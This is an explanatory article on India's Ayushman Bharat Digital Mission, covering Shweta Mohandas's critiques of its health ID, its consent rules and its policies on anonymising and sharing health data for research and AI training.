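# Shweta Mohandas on India's Digital Health Mission and the Governance of Health Data

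## What is India's digital health mission, and what has Shweta Mohandas written about it?

The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission is the Indian government's programme to link health records nationwide, so that a doctor in one hospital can read a patient's records from another if the patient agrees. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in August 2020 as the National Digital Health Mission, and the government later renamed it. The National Health Authority (NHA), a central government body, runs it and issues its data policies.

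Shweta Mohandas, a lawyer, has written about Indian health data since 2018, two years before the mission's launch. She has done this work at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in India whose areas of work include privacy, accessibility and intellectual property. Most of her texts on health data concern what protects patients once their records can be shared. Those protections depend a good deal on how the system moves records.

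### How the system works

Each patient who joins receives a 14-digit health ID, now called the ABHA (Ayushman Bharat Health Account) number, which links the patient's records from hospitals, laboratories, insurers and public health programmes. One national registry lists doctors and other health professionals, including practitioners of traditional medicine, and another lists public and private hospitals, clinics, laboratories and pharmacies. *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes these parts and two later additions, an open network for booking appointments, called the Unified Health Interface, and an exchange for insurance claims.

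The records stay with the hospital or laboratory that made them, rather than all being stored on a central government server. The mission's planners call this arrangement "federated", though they allowed for a "minimum data set" at the central and state levels. In *Privacy, Policy and Preparedness and the Road Towards India's Digital Health Ecosystem*, Mohandas points out a drawback of federation, which is that each provider has to set up its own servers and keep them secure.

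The consent manager is an electronic system through which a patient gives, refuses or withdraws permission for a provider to share a record with whoever requests it. The National Digital Health Mission's 2020 privacy rules, the *Health Data Management Policy*, prohibit a consent manager from reading or storing the records whose release it arranges. It keeps a log of permissions. Each permission is a "consent artifact", a machine-readable document that specifies what the patient has agreed to share.

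Suppose a woman goes to a district hospital with chest pain. At the entrance she scans a QR code with an app on her phone. The app sends demographic details from her ABHA account, but no medical records, to the hospital's computer system, which gives her a place in the queue. After a doctor examines her, the hospital's software turns the prescription and test results into digital records. The hospital links these records to her ABHA number and keeps the files.

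Three months later she sees a heart specialist at a private clinic. If the clinic has joined the network, it can request her earlier records, and she gets a notification in her health record app. She checks what the clinic wants and for how long, then approves. The consent manager logs the approval, the hospital releases the records from its own server, and the specialist reads them. She can later withdraw her permission, and the consent manager must then pass the withdrawal on.

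In legal terms, the woman is the data principal, the person whom the data describe. The hospital and the clinic are data fiduciaries because they decide why and how to process her data. A company that runs the hospital's software on its behalf is a data processor.

Two other terms are common in the debate. Sensitive personal data is a legal category with stricter protection, and earlier Indian data protection bills included health data in it. Anonymisation means altering data so that nobody can identify the person it describes. The 2020 policy requires this change to be irreversible. Anonymisation matters because the government also wants to use anonymised records for research, health planning and artificial intelligence.

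In practice, the process tends to fail at the specialist's request. For *From Infrastructure to Impact*, Kommuru and Agarwal (2026) interviewed 15 people from government bodies, development organisations, start-ups and large healthcare companies between January and March 2026. They found that patients often do not know a notification has arrived, and that first-time users struggle with the app. In public hospitals, where tests are free, clinicians often find it quicker to order the test again. Some of the people they consulted suggested replacing the whole exchange with a QR scan and a PIN or fingerprint at the desk, much like a mobile payment. That would probably lead to more records being shared, but it would also leave the patient less time to look at what she is agreeing to.

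### From the 2017 health policy to the 2022 draft

India's digital health mission grew out of earlier government plans. In 2017 the Government of India approved a National Health Policy that relied heavily on digital tools. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, then proposed a National Health Stack, a set of shared software components for governments, insurers, hospitals and patients, in a paper that BloombergQuint dates to 2018. The health ministry then asked a committee to work out how to build the stack. The committee's chairman, J. Satyanarayana, also headed the authority that issues Aadhaar, India's 12-digit national identity number, at the time.

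The committee responded with the National Digital Health Blueprint of 2019. The blueprint sets out 35 building blocks, including the health ID and the consent manager, and recommends a new government organisation, the National Digital Health Mission, to lead the work. NRCeS, a national centre for health record standards, has put the text online.

The National Health Authority's *Strategy Overview* (2020) came out in July, and Modi announced the mission on 15 August. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co, the NHA released draft privacy rules for the whole country's health data on 26 August and set a deadline of 21 September for comments, less than four weeks later. The final Health Data Management Policy followed on 14 December 2020. The national rollout, under the new name, began in September 2021.

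On 23 April 2022 the NHA issued a revised version, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's *Draft Health Data Management Policy* (2022), and took comments until 21 May. The revision seems to have been modest. In its submission to the consultation, *Comments on the Draft Health Data Management Policy, Version 02*, SFLC.in judged the text to be largely the same as the 2020 policy.

The April 2022 draft did not take effect that year. On 20 December 2022, the health minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, answered a question in the Rajya Sabha (2022), the upper house of Parliament, about limits on the use of shared data. He said the December 2020 policy sets the minimum standards for everyone in the mission. In her 2024 article, Mohandas called the April 2022 text the latest version but still cited it as a draft. It is unclear whether the NHA has since finalised or replaced it. Both versions are policy, not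 statute, as Mohandas often points out.

There are small inconsistencies between the CIS texts and the official documents, and among the official documents themselves, none of which affects Mohandas's arguments. For instance, she credits the NHA with the 2017 health policy and dates the consultation paper on the Unified Health Interface to March 2023, although her footnote gives 13 January. In his reply to Parliament, Mandaviya named the health ministry as the publisher of the December 2020 policy, while the Press Information Bureau's *National Health Authority releases revised draft of Heath Data Management (HDM) policy* (2022) credits the NHA.

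### Size and actual use in 2026

As of 12 August 2026, the government counted 964.3 million ABHA numbers, more than 1.1 billion linked health records, over 547,000 registered facilities and more than 1.05 million registered professionals, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Affordable and Accessible Healthcare for All* (2026). There were 147 million ABHA numbers in 2021, 506 million in 2023 and 845 million in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission crosses 90 crore health accounts*.

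It is harder to tell how many people hold these IDs. Kommuru and Agarwal think the number of distinct, active patients is significantly lower than the headline count, because the mission's dashboard data show many duplicate accounts. They also report that CoWIN, the government's Covid-19 vaccination platform, created about 130 million of the first accounts without asking for separate, explicit consent. If most of those accounts date from 2021, they make up nearly nine tenths of that year's total. The 964 million IDs have 1.1 billion records between them, or little more than one each, which is few for a programme meant to build up medical histories over time.

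Registration also overstates how many facilities take part, because a clinic can be registered without exchanging any data. In July 2026 the health ministry counted 272,000 facilities with software that can connect to the mission, compared with 533,000 in the registry, according to The Pioneer's *Ayushman Bharat Digital mission now one of world's largest health ecosystems*. That is about half, up from 44 per cent in December 2024.

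At that earlier date, 131,065 government facilities used such software but only 21,479 private ones did, or one in seven of the total, according to the Press Information Bureau's *More than 68.97 Cr ABHA have been created* (2024). A shortage of private providers can hardly explain the low private share, since India had 43,486 private hospitals and 25,778 public ones in 2020, according to figures Mohandas cites.

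Patients use the QR check-in service more than any other part of the mission. By 7 August 2026 it had handled 250 million outpatient registrations and was running at 30,800 facilities, with nearly 400,000 patients a day, according to *ANI*'s report *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026). The Press Information Bureau cites a study by the Indian Institute of Health Management Research in which the service cut waiting times from about an hour to between two and five minutes. This benefits patients, but teams on the ground told Kommuru and Agarwal that at the busiest hospitals the crowd moves on to the specialist referral desks. The check-in transmits demographic details but no medical history.

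Kommuru and Agarwal describe the retrieval of records from other facilities, which is the mission's purpose, as "extremely low", but they give no figure. They partly blame the financial incentives, which include 20 rupees per ABHA number and so reward enrolment over use. In Rajasthan, for example, public hospitals enrol patients automatically at the front desk, yet fewer than 20 per cent of the IDs there link to an electronic health record.

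### Mohandas's texts

The biographical note in her 2024 article places Mohandas at CIS, where she works on the privacy implications of new technologies and on the case for better data protection law. Her writing on health data runs from formal submissions to newspaper opinion:

- 2018: comments on the draft Digital Information Security in Healthcare Act (DISHA), a health data law that the government later dropped. She wrote them with Amber Sinha.
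- September 2020: the CIS response to the draft Health Data Management Policy, by Mohandas, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Comments and recommendations to the National Digital Health Mission*. Her co-authors were Pallavi Bedi, Shweta Reddy and Saumyaa Naidu.
- February 2022: an article with Bedi in *Medianama*, "The Data Protection Bill 2021: A Missed Health Opportunity".
- 2022: a joint submission by many organisations on the revised draft of the policy.
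- Early 2023: a joint submission on the Unified Health Interface. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, organised the work, and Mohandas and Bedi took part for CIS, according to a notice on the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Governance Blog*.
- June 2023: an article with Bedi in *The Quint* on the leak of personal data from CoWIN.
- 2024: "Privacy, Policy and Preparedness", an article for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.
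- November 2024: a CIS study of AI in Indian healthcare, written with colleagues.
- February 2025: a report on a roundtable, in which the views are largely those of the participants.

Only some of this work can therefore be attributed to Mohandas alone. The 2024 article, which she wrote by herself, is the broadest. She accepts the aim and writes that a digitised system "will benefit most people in India". Her objections fall under the three words of the article's title.

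Mohandas thinks India's general data protection law of 2023 gives health data too little protection. She also criticizes the government for issuing a string of policy documents that often do not refer to one another. For example, the Health Data Management Policy provides for a data protection officer for the mission, while the data-sharing guidelines for the state health insurance scheme set up an officer and a committee with similar duties. A hospital that falls under both cannot easily tell which takes precedence. She proposes a single searchable compendium, or a public dashboard in several Indian languages that shows which policies are in force.

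Mohandas's concerns about India's preparedness may be the most persuasive to people outside the privacy debate. She cites figures showing that India had 6.1 doctors and 10.6 nurses and midwives per 10,000 people, well below the World Health Organization threshold of 44.5 for the three groups combined. About half the population used the internet in 2022, families often share one phone, and the authorities shut the internet down 84 times that year. Security was also weak, and in 2022 a ransomware attack hit the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, the country's leading public hospital. She asks for offline options, for services that work on basic phones, and for paper to remain available until everyone has a working connection.

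The 2026 interviews support much of this. Kommuru and Agarwal describe doctors with two to five minutes per patient, for whom the digital steps can add time, and mid-sized providers that face integration costs of 3 to 5 million rupees. But they would still push facilities to join the mission, by making basic participation a condition for joining the state insurance scheme and by routing larger insurance claims through the mission's exchange. Mohandas instead suggests spending more on physical infrastructure before investing further in the digital system, and warns in the same article that incorrect or incomplete data could lead to misdiagnosis. The value of a mandate depends largely on whether overstretched hospitals would respond by keeping better records or merely by producing more of them.

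## Do the health ID and the consent rules protect patients?

The mission's rules, as written, give patients considerable control over who reads their records, but they offer much less protection to a patient whose hospital ignores the rules or who received a health ID without asking for one. Mohandas and her co-authors at CIS raised both concerns in September 2020, before the mission had a final privacy policy, and much of what has happened since supports them.

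They commented on the August 2020 draft of the Health Data Management Policy clause by clause, usually proposing a remedy. The NHA approved the final text three months later, so readers can check which proposals it includes.

### Consent and the consent manager

Under clause 9 of the National Digital Health Mission's draft, a hospital could collect or process personal data only with the patient's consent. The hospital had to ensure that this consent was free, informed, specific, clearly given, and about as easy to withdraw as to give. Mohandas and colleagues did not object to the standard, but they saw nothing that would put the hospital's duty into practice. They suggested borrowing the idea of demonstrable consent from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The hospital would store a copy of each consent, and investigators could later ask to see it.

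This objection was only partly right. Clause 28.3 of the draft already required hospitals to keep an auditable record of every consent under which they had shared data. But the draft did not require a similar record of the consent a hospital obtains when it first collects the data, and neither does the approved policy. So a patient who approves a request on her phone leaves a record in the consent manager's log, but the policy requires no such record when a patient agrees aloud at a registration desk.

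The draft was even less clear about the consent manager. It defined the manager as "an entity or an individual" and allowed the NHA or any other service provider to play the role. It was unclear whether a consent manager counted as a data fiduciary, a data processor or neither, and therefore which duties it had. One clause seemed to let it collect medical data. Mohandas and her co-authors asked the NHA to classify consent managers as fiduciaries or processors, so that the coming data protection law would bind them directly. They also wanted the policy to require the NHA to cooperate with the future data protection authority in regulating consent managers.

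The National Digital Health Mission's approved policy addressed the practical worry with its ban on reading or storing the records, but it did not settle the legal one. It redefined the consent manager as "an electronic system", and a patient cannot hold software responsible. The clause on sanctions mentions an "entity responsible for managing consent managers", but the policy does not explain what kind of entity that is.

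India's general data protection law now fills part of this gap. The government issued rules under the DPDP Act in November 2025. An explainer from the Press Information Bureau defines a consent manager as an entity with a single platform for giving, managing, reviewing and withdrawing consent. It must register with the Data Protection Board, the regulator under the Act. The official text, reproduced on the DPDP Wiki, requires the applicant to be a company incorporated in India with sufficient technical, operational and financial capacity and a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. Once registered, the company must act in a fiduciary capacity towards the people whose consent it manages and avoid conflicts of interest, according to SGCMS's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDPA) Rules, 2025*. It must also keep consent records for at least seven years, according to EY's *The Digital Personal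 Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025). Lidings' *India's DPDPA implementing regulations come into force* gives 14 November 2026 as the date the registration rule takes effect.

This largely answers the 2020 objection for a company that registers, because the company is a legal person that now has duties and a regulator above it. The position is less clear for the health mission. The NHA is a government body, so a consent manager that it runs itself would seem to fail the first condition. The 2020 health policy also defines "consent manager" in its own way, and does not require one to register with the Board or cooperate with it.

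### Patients' rights over their records

Parents consent for anyone under 18, and a nominee or relative consents for a patient who is too ill to do so. Mohandas and her co-authors noticed that the draft had no rule for when the child turns 18 or the patient recovers. They proposed a provision like the one in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, under which the person then takes over all the rights, including those over information that a parent or guardian had agreed to share.

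The approved policy gives children part of this by letting them opt out of the system when they turn 18, a cruder right than the one proposed. It gives patients who recover no such right. The NHA also loosened the clause on illness by extending it to emergencies and no longer requiring the relative to prove the patient's medical condition. That is sensible in an emergency, but it makes the lack of a rule on recovery matter more.

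Another gap concerned data processors, such as the software company that hosts a hospital's records. Clause 14 entitled patients to a list of the data fiduciaries that had received their data, but not of the processors. The authors wanted processors on the list, but the NHA did not change the clause. The draft already required the hospital's privacy notice to name any processors with whom it might share data, but a notice of possible recipients is less useful than a list of actual ones.

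The authors also criticised the complaints process. A patient had to start with the hospital's grievance officer, who had a month to resolve the complaint, then go to the mission's data protection officer, and finally to the health ministry or the courts. The Personal Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament, would have let her complain directly to an independent authority. The authors wanted the policy and every hospital's privacy notice to mention that right, and thought Parliament should pass the bill before the NHA introduced any policy. Access Now (2020), a digital rights organisation, argued in a submission of the same date that a platform of this size needed an independent data protection authority, which India did not have.

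In the approved policy the route is shorter and arguably worse. After the hospital, the patient can turn to the mission's own grievance redressal officer, and there the procedure stops. She can presumably still sue, since the policy leaves other legal remedies intact, but within the system the programme has the last word on complaints about itself. The Gazette of India's *DPDP Rules 2025* (2025) comes close to what the authors asked for, as it requires privacy notices to explain how to complain to the Data Protection Board. The Act takes full effect only by 2027, however, according to Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Between Flow and Friction*. (She works at a French research centre that happens to share the name of the Indian CIS.)

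### Can patients refuse or delete the ID?

Under clause 16.4 of the draft, nobody would lose access to a health service merely for lacking a health ID. Mohandas and her co-authors called this promise commendable but doubted that it would work. They wrote that Aadhaar had come with a similar promise, and that experience had shown such promises are not fully effective. This is unsurprising, because the clerk who asks for the number is the first person to apply the rule, and a sick patient is in a poor position to argue. Mohandas and her co-authors asked for strict guidelines for every institution, mandatory independent investigations wherever evidence of exclusion emerged, and liability for the institutions at fault, especially public ones. They also wanted research into why the earlier promises had failed.

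In an August 2020 rebuttal that Scroll.in published, the NHA wrote that the health ID was "purely voluntary" and that the law did not permit it to make Aadhaar mandatory for creating one. Scroll.in replied that Aadhaar was already mandatory in a range of health programmes, including cash assistance for tuberculosis patients. This explains why the assurance convinced few critics, though it did not prove that the health ID would become mandatory too.

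The promise in the approved policy is broader. It names private as well as government bodies, and it covers patients who have an ID but will not disclose it, or who refuse to let a hospital process data their care does not require. The policy does not provide for investigations or liability.

People have since faced pressure to enrol. Chandrasekhar reports that some states made the number mandatory for government health schemes, although the article she cites for this is about the Central Government Health Scheme, which covers central government employees and pensioners. She also says the website of ICICI Lombard, a large insurer, gives detailed instructions for getting a number and mentions only at the bottom of the page that the number is optional.

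The most serious evidence is that some people were reportedly given health IDs without a chance to refuse. In January 2021 the health ministry allowed health applications to use Aadhaar when creating IDs, and CoWIN offered to create one for people who booked a vaccination with Aadhaar. CoWIN's privacy policy called this "purely optional". But according to an article on the website of the Centre for Internet and Society, press reports described people who booked with Aadhaar and then found a health ID on their vaccination certificate, though neither CoWIN nor the vaccination centres had given them a separate consent form. The ID was supposed to be a pilot in six union territories at the time, but people across the country were receiving one. CoWIN had no privacy policy until the Delhi High Court ordered it to publish one in June 2021.

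The article relies on newspapers, but Kommuru and Agarwal's later estimate of about 130 million accounts created this way suggests that the problem was widespread. It is also relevant to another of the 2020 objections. Clause 17 of the draft let data fiduciaries apply to issue health IDs without setting eligibility conditions, which Mohandas and her co-authors had asked for. The approved policy only promises that the mission will specify them later.

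People who signed up directly in the six territories did see a consent form. It asked them to let the mission use and share their ID for "purposes as may be notified by NDHM from time to time". This is hard to reconcile with the policy's requirement that consent be for a particular purpose.

Someone who discovers an unwanted ID can in principle get rid of it. The approved policy lets patients opt out at any time, delete the ID, unlink their records from it and demand the removal of the linked data. The mission may also let them deactivate the ID temporarily, which suspends every permission to share their data. CoWIN users did not learn of this option, according to the CIS article. Other laws can require a hospital to keep its records, in which case a patient who deletes her ID removes the link between her files but not the files themselves.

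### The rules applied to an invented patient

Suppose Meena, a 45-year-old domestic worker, books a vaccination in 2021 with her Aadhaar number and ends up with a health ID. She gave no specific consent, so the ID breaches clause 9 of the policy that the NHA approved in December 2020. She does not complain because she has not noticed the number on her certificate. Even if she had complained, she would have made little progress because, according to the CIS article, the mission had not yet appointed its data protection officer or its grievance officer.

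A year later, the receptionist at a private clinic tells Meena that it only sees patients who have the number. Clause 16.4 prohibits this, but she will probably look for the number rather than complain. To complain, she would have to write to the clinic's own grievance officer and wait for up to a month. If the complaint succeeded, the mission could suspend the clinic's registration or exclude it from the network, but the policy provides for no fine or compensation.

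Then a bus hits her, and she arrives at a hospital unconscious. She never named a nominee, so her brother proves that they are related and consents for her. The hospital obtains her earlier records and learns that she is allergic to penicillin, as the designers of the rules intended.

After she recovers, no clause requires the hospital to tell her what her brother agreed to. Under the policy, she could see every consent through her health ID and withdraw any of them, but she shares a phone with her son and has never opened the app. If she asks the hospital who has her data, it must name the other hospitals and clinics that have it, but not the company that runs its software.

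The rules help Meena when the hospital has its own reasons to follow them. Otherwise, they help only if she knows about them and has the time to complain.

### What the NHA changed, and the 2022 draft

SFLC.in, a digital rights group, has written that the NHA finalised the 2020 draft "without making any changes". A comparison of the two texts shows that this is wrong. One of the additions, the right to opt out at 18, is something that SFLC.in had itself requested. Since several groups asked for similar things, it is hard to tell whose comments persuaded the NHA. The smaller CIS proposals had mixed results:

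| Proposal by Mohandas and colleagues | Approved policy of December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Delete or explain a confusing sentence in the definition of sensitive personal data | Sentence gone; the definition now refers to government rules of 2011 |
| Revise the policy when circumstances require it, not every year | Adopted |
| Notify participants of each revision | Publication on the website only |
| Let parents attest to their identity without documents | Parents must still prove identity and relationship |
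| Lower the age of consent and give data fiduciaries more responsibility for children's data | Age of consent still 18 |
| Specify the members and powers of the governing committees | Left to the mission |
| Set selection criteria for the data protection officer | None, beyond being a government officer |

Some of the changes made patients worse off. The draft required the NHA to ensure that patients heard about data breaches. The approved policy requires hospitals to report breaches to the mission and to whichever bodies the law specifies, but the breach clause no longer mentions patients.

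The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's April 2022 draft would have reversed several of the gains. It removed the clause on opting out and deleting the ID, along with temporary deactivation and the opt-out at 18. It also replaced the detailed rights to correct and erase data with a general reference to rights under other laws. The draft allowed processing without consent in a medical emergency, in the interest of public health or on a court order. SFLC.in objected that "public health" was undefined and could cover a great deal.

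The sharpest dispute was over a new clause under which government hospitals and health programmes would issue the number to everyone who used them. SFLC.in argued that this made the ID mandatory. The draft justifies the clause on the practical ground that each hospital and programme now assigns its own number, so one patient ends up with many. It still promises that nobody will go without care for lacking an ID. Patients would therefore get a number almost automatically but could still choose whether to link and share their records. This is less strict than SFLC.in argued, but the ID would be far from "purely voluntary" because patients would have no right to delete it.

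Kundu, Mohandas and Bedi responded to this draft in *Comments to the Draft National Health Data Management Policy 2.0*, a joint submission with Access Now, the Internet Freedom Foundation, the health organisation Swasti and several others. The signatories set out broad concerns that they considered essential to address before the policy's launch, rather than commenting clause by clause. The Internet Freedom Foundation also sent its own comments to the consultation, which it summarises in *Second time’s not the charm*. It objected that the draft had a weak legal basis, left too many matters for later decision, relied too heavily on Aadhaar, and lacked strict controls on access to health data.

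### The case for the design

The government's defence rests on consent and on where the records are stored. In its 2020 rebuttal, the NHA insisted that nobody could capture, share or use data without the citizen's "explicit and informed consent". It also argued that critics had misread the draft's definitions. It said the draft listed matters such as political belief as sensitive personal data so that they would get the highest protection if they ever entered the system, and that the government had no plan to collect them. The approved policy limits central data to the minimum needed to create and maintain IDs. This reduces what an attacker could take from one place, but it doesn't affect whether people agreed to have an ID.

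The Synergia Foundation's independent analysis, *Digital Health Data Policy*, credits the NHA's policy with recognising that those who handle health data must be accountable. It objects that the NHA borrowed definitions from a bill while Parliament was still debating it, and favours an independent regulator under a general law instead.

Chandrasekhar gives the fullest account of the benefits. She describes an imaginary patient who uses a popular telemedicine app to get birth control and must repeatedly collect, digitise and upload her records for the doctor, the laboratory and the insurer. A consent manager would spare her most of that work. Chandrasekhar thinks it could also cut costs for small healthcare providers and reduce the fatigue that makes people approve requests without reading them.

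She nevertheless concludes that the design treats consent mainly as a burden to reduce, and gives patients little opportunity to question whether a record needs to be digital at all. She contrasts this design with India's 2017 law on HIV, which requires an explanation that the patient can understand, and counselling before and after a test. She suggests slowing the process down a little. Consent managers would have to check regularly that people understand what they are approving, and each new request would show people the permissions they have already given.

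Some of the people Kommuru and Agarwal consulted would like the opposite, a QR scan and PIN. The display seems the more realistic of her two ideas because a patient could read it in a few seconds. Comprehension checks would be difficult in a crowded public hospital and might lead even more clinicians to skip the request and repeat the test.

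## Can patients' records be shared for research and used to train AI?

India's digital health mission requires a hospital to get a patient's consent before sharing records that identify her. If the hospital first removes the identifying details, the Health Data Management Policy lets it share the data for research and product development, and the clause that allows this does not mention consent. Patients' protection then depends on how thoroughly the hospital must remove those details.

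### What the policy allows

Clause 29 of the National Digital Health Mission's approved policy lets hospitals and other data fiduciaries release anonymised or de-identified data "in an aggregated form". Permitted purposes include clinical research, statistics, policymaking and "the development and promotion of diagnostic solutions", and the mission can add more. Applicants must give their name, their purpose and a contact person, and then get approval. They must not do anything that re-identifies a patient, even unknowingly.

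De-identification is weaker than anonymisation, which has to be irreversible. To de-identify a record, the hospital removes or masks names and numbers, or replaces them with a code that is unique to the patient but does not identify her on its own. Anyone who has the list that matches codes to names can link the record back to her. Yet clause 29 allows both methods for the same purposes, so a hospital that cannot anonymise its records can de-identify them instead.

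It is unclear how far the clause covers AI. If "aggregated" means totals and averages, the data would be little use to a company that needs thousands of individual X-rays to train a model. If it means records pooled from many patients, the clause allows much more. The clause's mention of diagnostic products suggests the broader reading.

It is also unclear whether patients must consent. The policy lists anonymisation as a kind of processing, and processing personal data requires consent, so a hospital arguably must ask patients before anonymising their records. In December 2022, the health minister told the Rajya Sabha that the policy prohibits sharing data with any other entity, including insurers and drug companies, without the individual's consent. That is true of identifiable records, but clause 29 does not require consent.

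### Should anonymisation have to be irreversible?

The policy defines anonymisation as an "irreversible process" after which nobody can identify the patient "through any means reasonably likely to be used". The August 2020 draft had the same definition, taken from the data protection bill. Mohandas and colleagues asked the NHA to delete "irreversible". CIS had made the same recommendation about the bill in February 2020, in a submission that Mohandas co-wrote.

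Their first reason was that many experts, including the government's own committee on data protection, had warned that people can often be re-identified from supposedly anonymous data. Their second reason was to leave room in the definition for research and advances in technology.

In an invented example of re-identification, a hospital releases records without names or ID numbers. One row describes a 34-year-old in a district of 2 million people who has a rare muscle disease and takes an antidepressant. If 2 per cent of the district's residents, or 40,000 people, are 34 and the disease affects one person in 100,000, the district would have an average of 0.4 patients of that age. A colleague who knows a 34-year-old woman there with the disease can be fairly confident that the row is hers, because the chance that nobody else in the district matches is about two in three. He learns from the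 row that she takes an antidepressant, and he needs no technical skill to do so.

The hospital could give her age as "30 to 39" and name only her state. In a state of 50 million people with the same age profile, about 100 people would match. But a researcher looking for a local cause of the disease could no longer use the data. If she had diabetes instead, and one person in ten had it, her exact age and district would match 4,000 people, and the original row would be fairly safe. The policy warns in general terms that demographic and location details can re-identify people.

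Mohandas and her co-authors offered two alternatives. One was the test in Brazil's data protection bill, which treats data as anonymised if nobody can identify the person using "reasonable and available technical means at the time of the processing". The Indian definition already contains a test of reasonable means, so the main change would have been the reference to time. A hospital's records could pass Brazil's test in 2020, and a leak in 2023 could then give outsiders the details they need to match those records to names.

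The other alternative was to require aggregation, so that hospitals would release totals instead of individual rows. This is safer, but a table of diagnoses by age and district would still show a "1" for the patient in the example. A table showing a high rate of HIV in one village would identify nobody, but it could harm everyone who lives there. The authors called this second problem "community privacy" and wanted a duty of fair and reasonable processing to apply even to aggregated data.

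Their proposal is hard to reconcile with another sentence in the same passage, where they called a "high threshold" appropriate because the bill exempted anonymised data from various rules. They suggested the threshold could apply later, if technology ever made anonymisation truly irreversible, which may never happen. But the exemptions would have applied from the start, so a looser definition would have let more data qualify for them immediately.

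The best defence of the proposal is that people will ignore a standard that is impossible to meet, while regulators can at least enforce a realistic one. This view is reasonable, but it means that whoever receives the data should have stricter duties, and the authors proposed such a duty only for aggregated data.

The NHA's final policy and the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's April 2022 draft both kept the word "irreversible". This did little for patients, since hospitals can choose de-identification instead. The 2020 comments did not discuss that option, which was probably the larger gap.

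### What hospitals and developers told CIS in 2024

CIS later studied what hospitals and companies do with health data. For *AI for Healthcare*, Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 people between January and April 2024: 150 medical professionals, 175 people from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies. They also interviewed 18 people, including doctors, developers, academics and policymakers. Amrita Sengupta led the study, with Mohandas as co-lead. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, an American university centre with corporate backing, helped fund it.

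About half of the institutions and half of the medical professionals surveyed used a roughly equal mix of open and proprietary data. Around 44 per cent of each group named open data from abroad, such as the United States and Europe, as a source. That figure is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how much of their data was foreign. Another popular answer, "publicly available" data, is harder to interpret because its examples ranged from Google Images to Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers.

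Interviewees described where AI developers got their data. An academic who works on machine learning said their team used mostly public datasets, most of them from European and American institutions. Start-ups took data from wherever they could, while large companies had the market power to make agreements with big hospitals, including government ones. An executive at a diagnostics start-up said the largest sources were teleradiology companies, which read scans for hospitals remotely. Policymakers said the government had not yet carried out its plans to share anonymised data. Indian records were therefore already reaching developers through private contracts before the official route existed.

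The survey also asked institutions and companies how they handle data:

| Practice | Healthcare institutions | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymise personal information | 86% | 78% |
| Replace sensitive details with artificial ones (pseudonymise) | 38% | 63% |
| Standardise data formats | 45% | 73% |
| Use benchmark datasets | 67% | 77% |
| Check datasets for imbalance | 36% | 70% |
| Try to remove bias against under-represented groups | 67% | 78% |

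The survey did not test what respondents meant by anonymisation, so its figures on the practice may be less reassuring than they look. An executive at a cancer diagnosis start-up told the researchers that the company anonymises images, separates them from patients' details and deletes a patient's data on request. If the company can still find a patient's images after separating them from her details, it has at most de-identified them. Access is not always controlled either, as only 46 per cent of medical professionals said that their workplace restricts patient data to authorised staff, and 32 per cent did not know.

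The answers about bias are also somewhat inconsistent. Two thirds of institutions said they try to remove bias from their datasets, but just over a third said they check for imbalance, which would seem to be the first step. Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions or given the answer that sounded best. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge both risks, since people completed the survey online and reported on their own conduct.

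They also acknowledge that the sample is not representative. They used purposive and convenience sampling to find people who already worked with healthcare AI. Of the medical professionals, 74 per cent practised in private facilities and 31 per cent in public ones (some did both), and only 1 per cent of the institutional respondents came from community health centres or clinics. The percentages on data sources and handling come from the 466 people who answered those questions. The researchers did not survey patients, and they tried but failed to find patient groups that focus on AI or health digitisation. The study is therefore useful evidence of what people in the industry say they do, but not of whether patients would accept it.

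### The conflict between bias and privacy

A shortage of Indian data can harm patients. A community health academic told the researchers that algorithms trained abroad learn to look for abnormalities in ways that may not suit Indian bodies. Sengupta and colleagues cite a global review of clinical AI in which the United States accounted for 48 per cent of datasets and authors and India for 1.6 per cent. More Indian records could help developers reduce this bias, but each release adds to the risk of re-identification or a leak.

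More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Academics in the study preferred data from private hospitals and called public health data "deeply flawed", while other interviewees said that datasets cover marginalised people poorly and often lack adequate information on caste and gender. A model trained on Indian records might still work badly for farm labourers if those records came from expensive city hospitals. To check, an auditor would want to know each patient's age, sex, caste and district, but these details also make patients easier to identify. Removing them protects patients' privacy but makes it harder to discover which groups a model works badly for.

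The study mainly recommends a standard sharing policy for everyone who collects health data. Patient groups, doctors, researchers and companies would help write it, and it would set out how hospitals should store data securely and anonymise it properly before sharing. This would help hospitals that now face several overlapping policies. But the study does not specify what counts as proper anonymisation, so the dispute over "irreversible" would return when people drafted the policy. The study also recommends that hospitals put accuracy before speed and, ideally, hire separate staff to enter data. One district hospital in Uttar Pradesh had created more than 2,000 health IDs in a day, at first without any data entry operators.

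They place a good deal of hope in audits, which check whether an AI system meets a set standard. Few companies seem to run them regularly, with just 7 per cent reporting regular security audits and vulnerability assessments. The authors recommend common standards, and suggest that the government, the medical profession or an independent board could lead the work. Developers would disclose some information about their models or training data so that outsiders could test them. Companies that audit themselves would publish the results, to reduce the risk of "audit-washing", in which a superficial check makes a bad system look safe. The authors admit that audits could burden hospitals that already struggle to afford AI. They could not measure how well audits work because practices varied so much.

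### Consent to AI training

According to the Centre for Internet and Society's report on three roundtables it held in 2024, participants pointed out that agreeing to a medical procedure is different from agreeing to let a company train AI on the resulting data. Anonymising the data does not resolve this objection. Participants also objected to forms that leave a patient no choice but to sign. Some suggested separate permissions for different uses, which patients could later withdraw.

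Under the health data policy, a hospital that wants to use identifiable records for a new purpose must ask for consent again. Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray because she has a cough. The hospital would need her consent again before giving the X-ray, with her name on it, to a company developing a tuberculosis detector. If it removes her name and relies on clause 29, it may not have to ask her.

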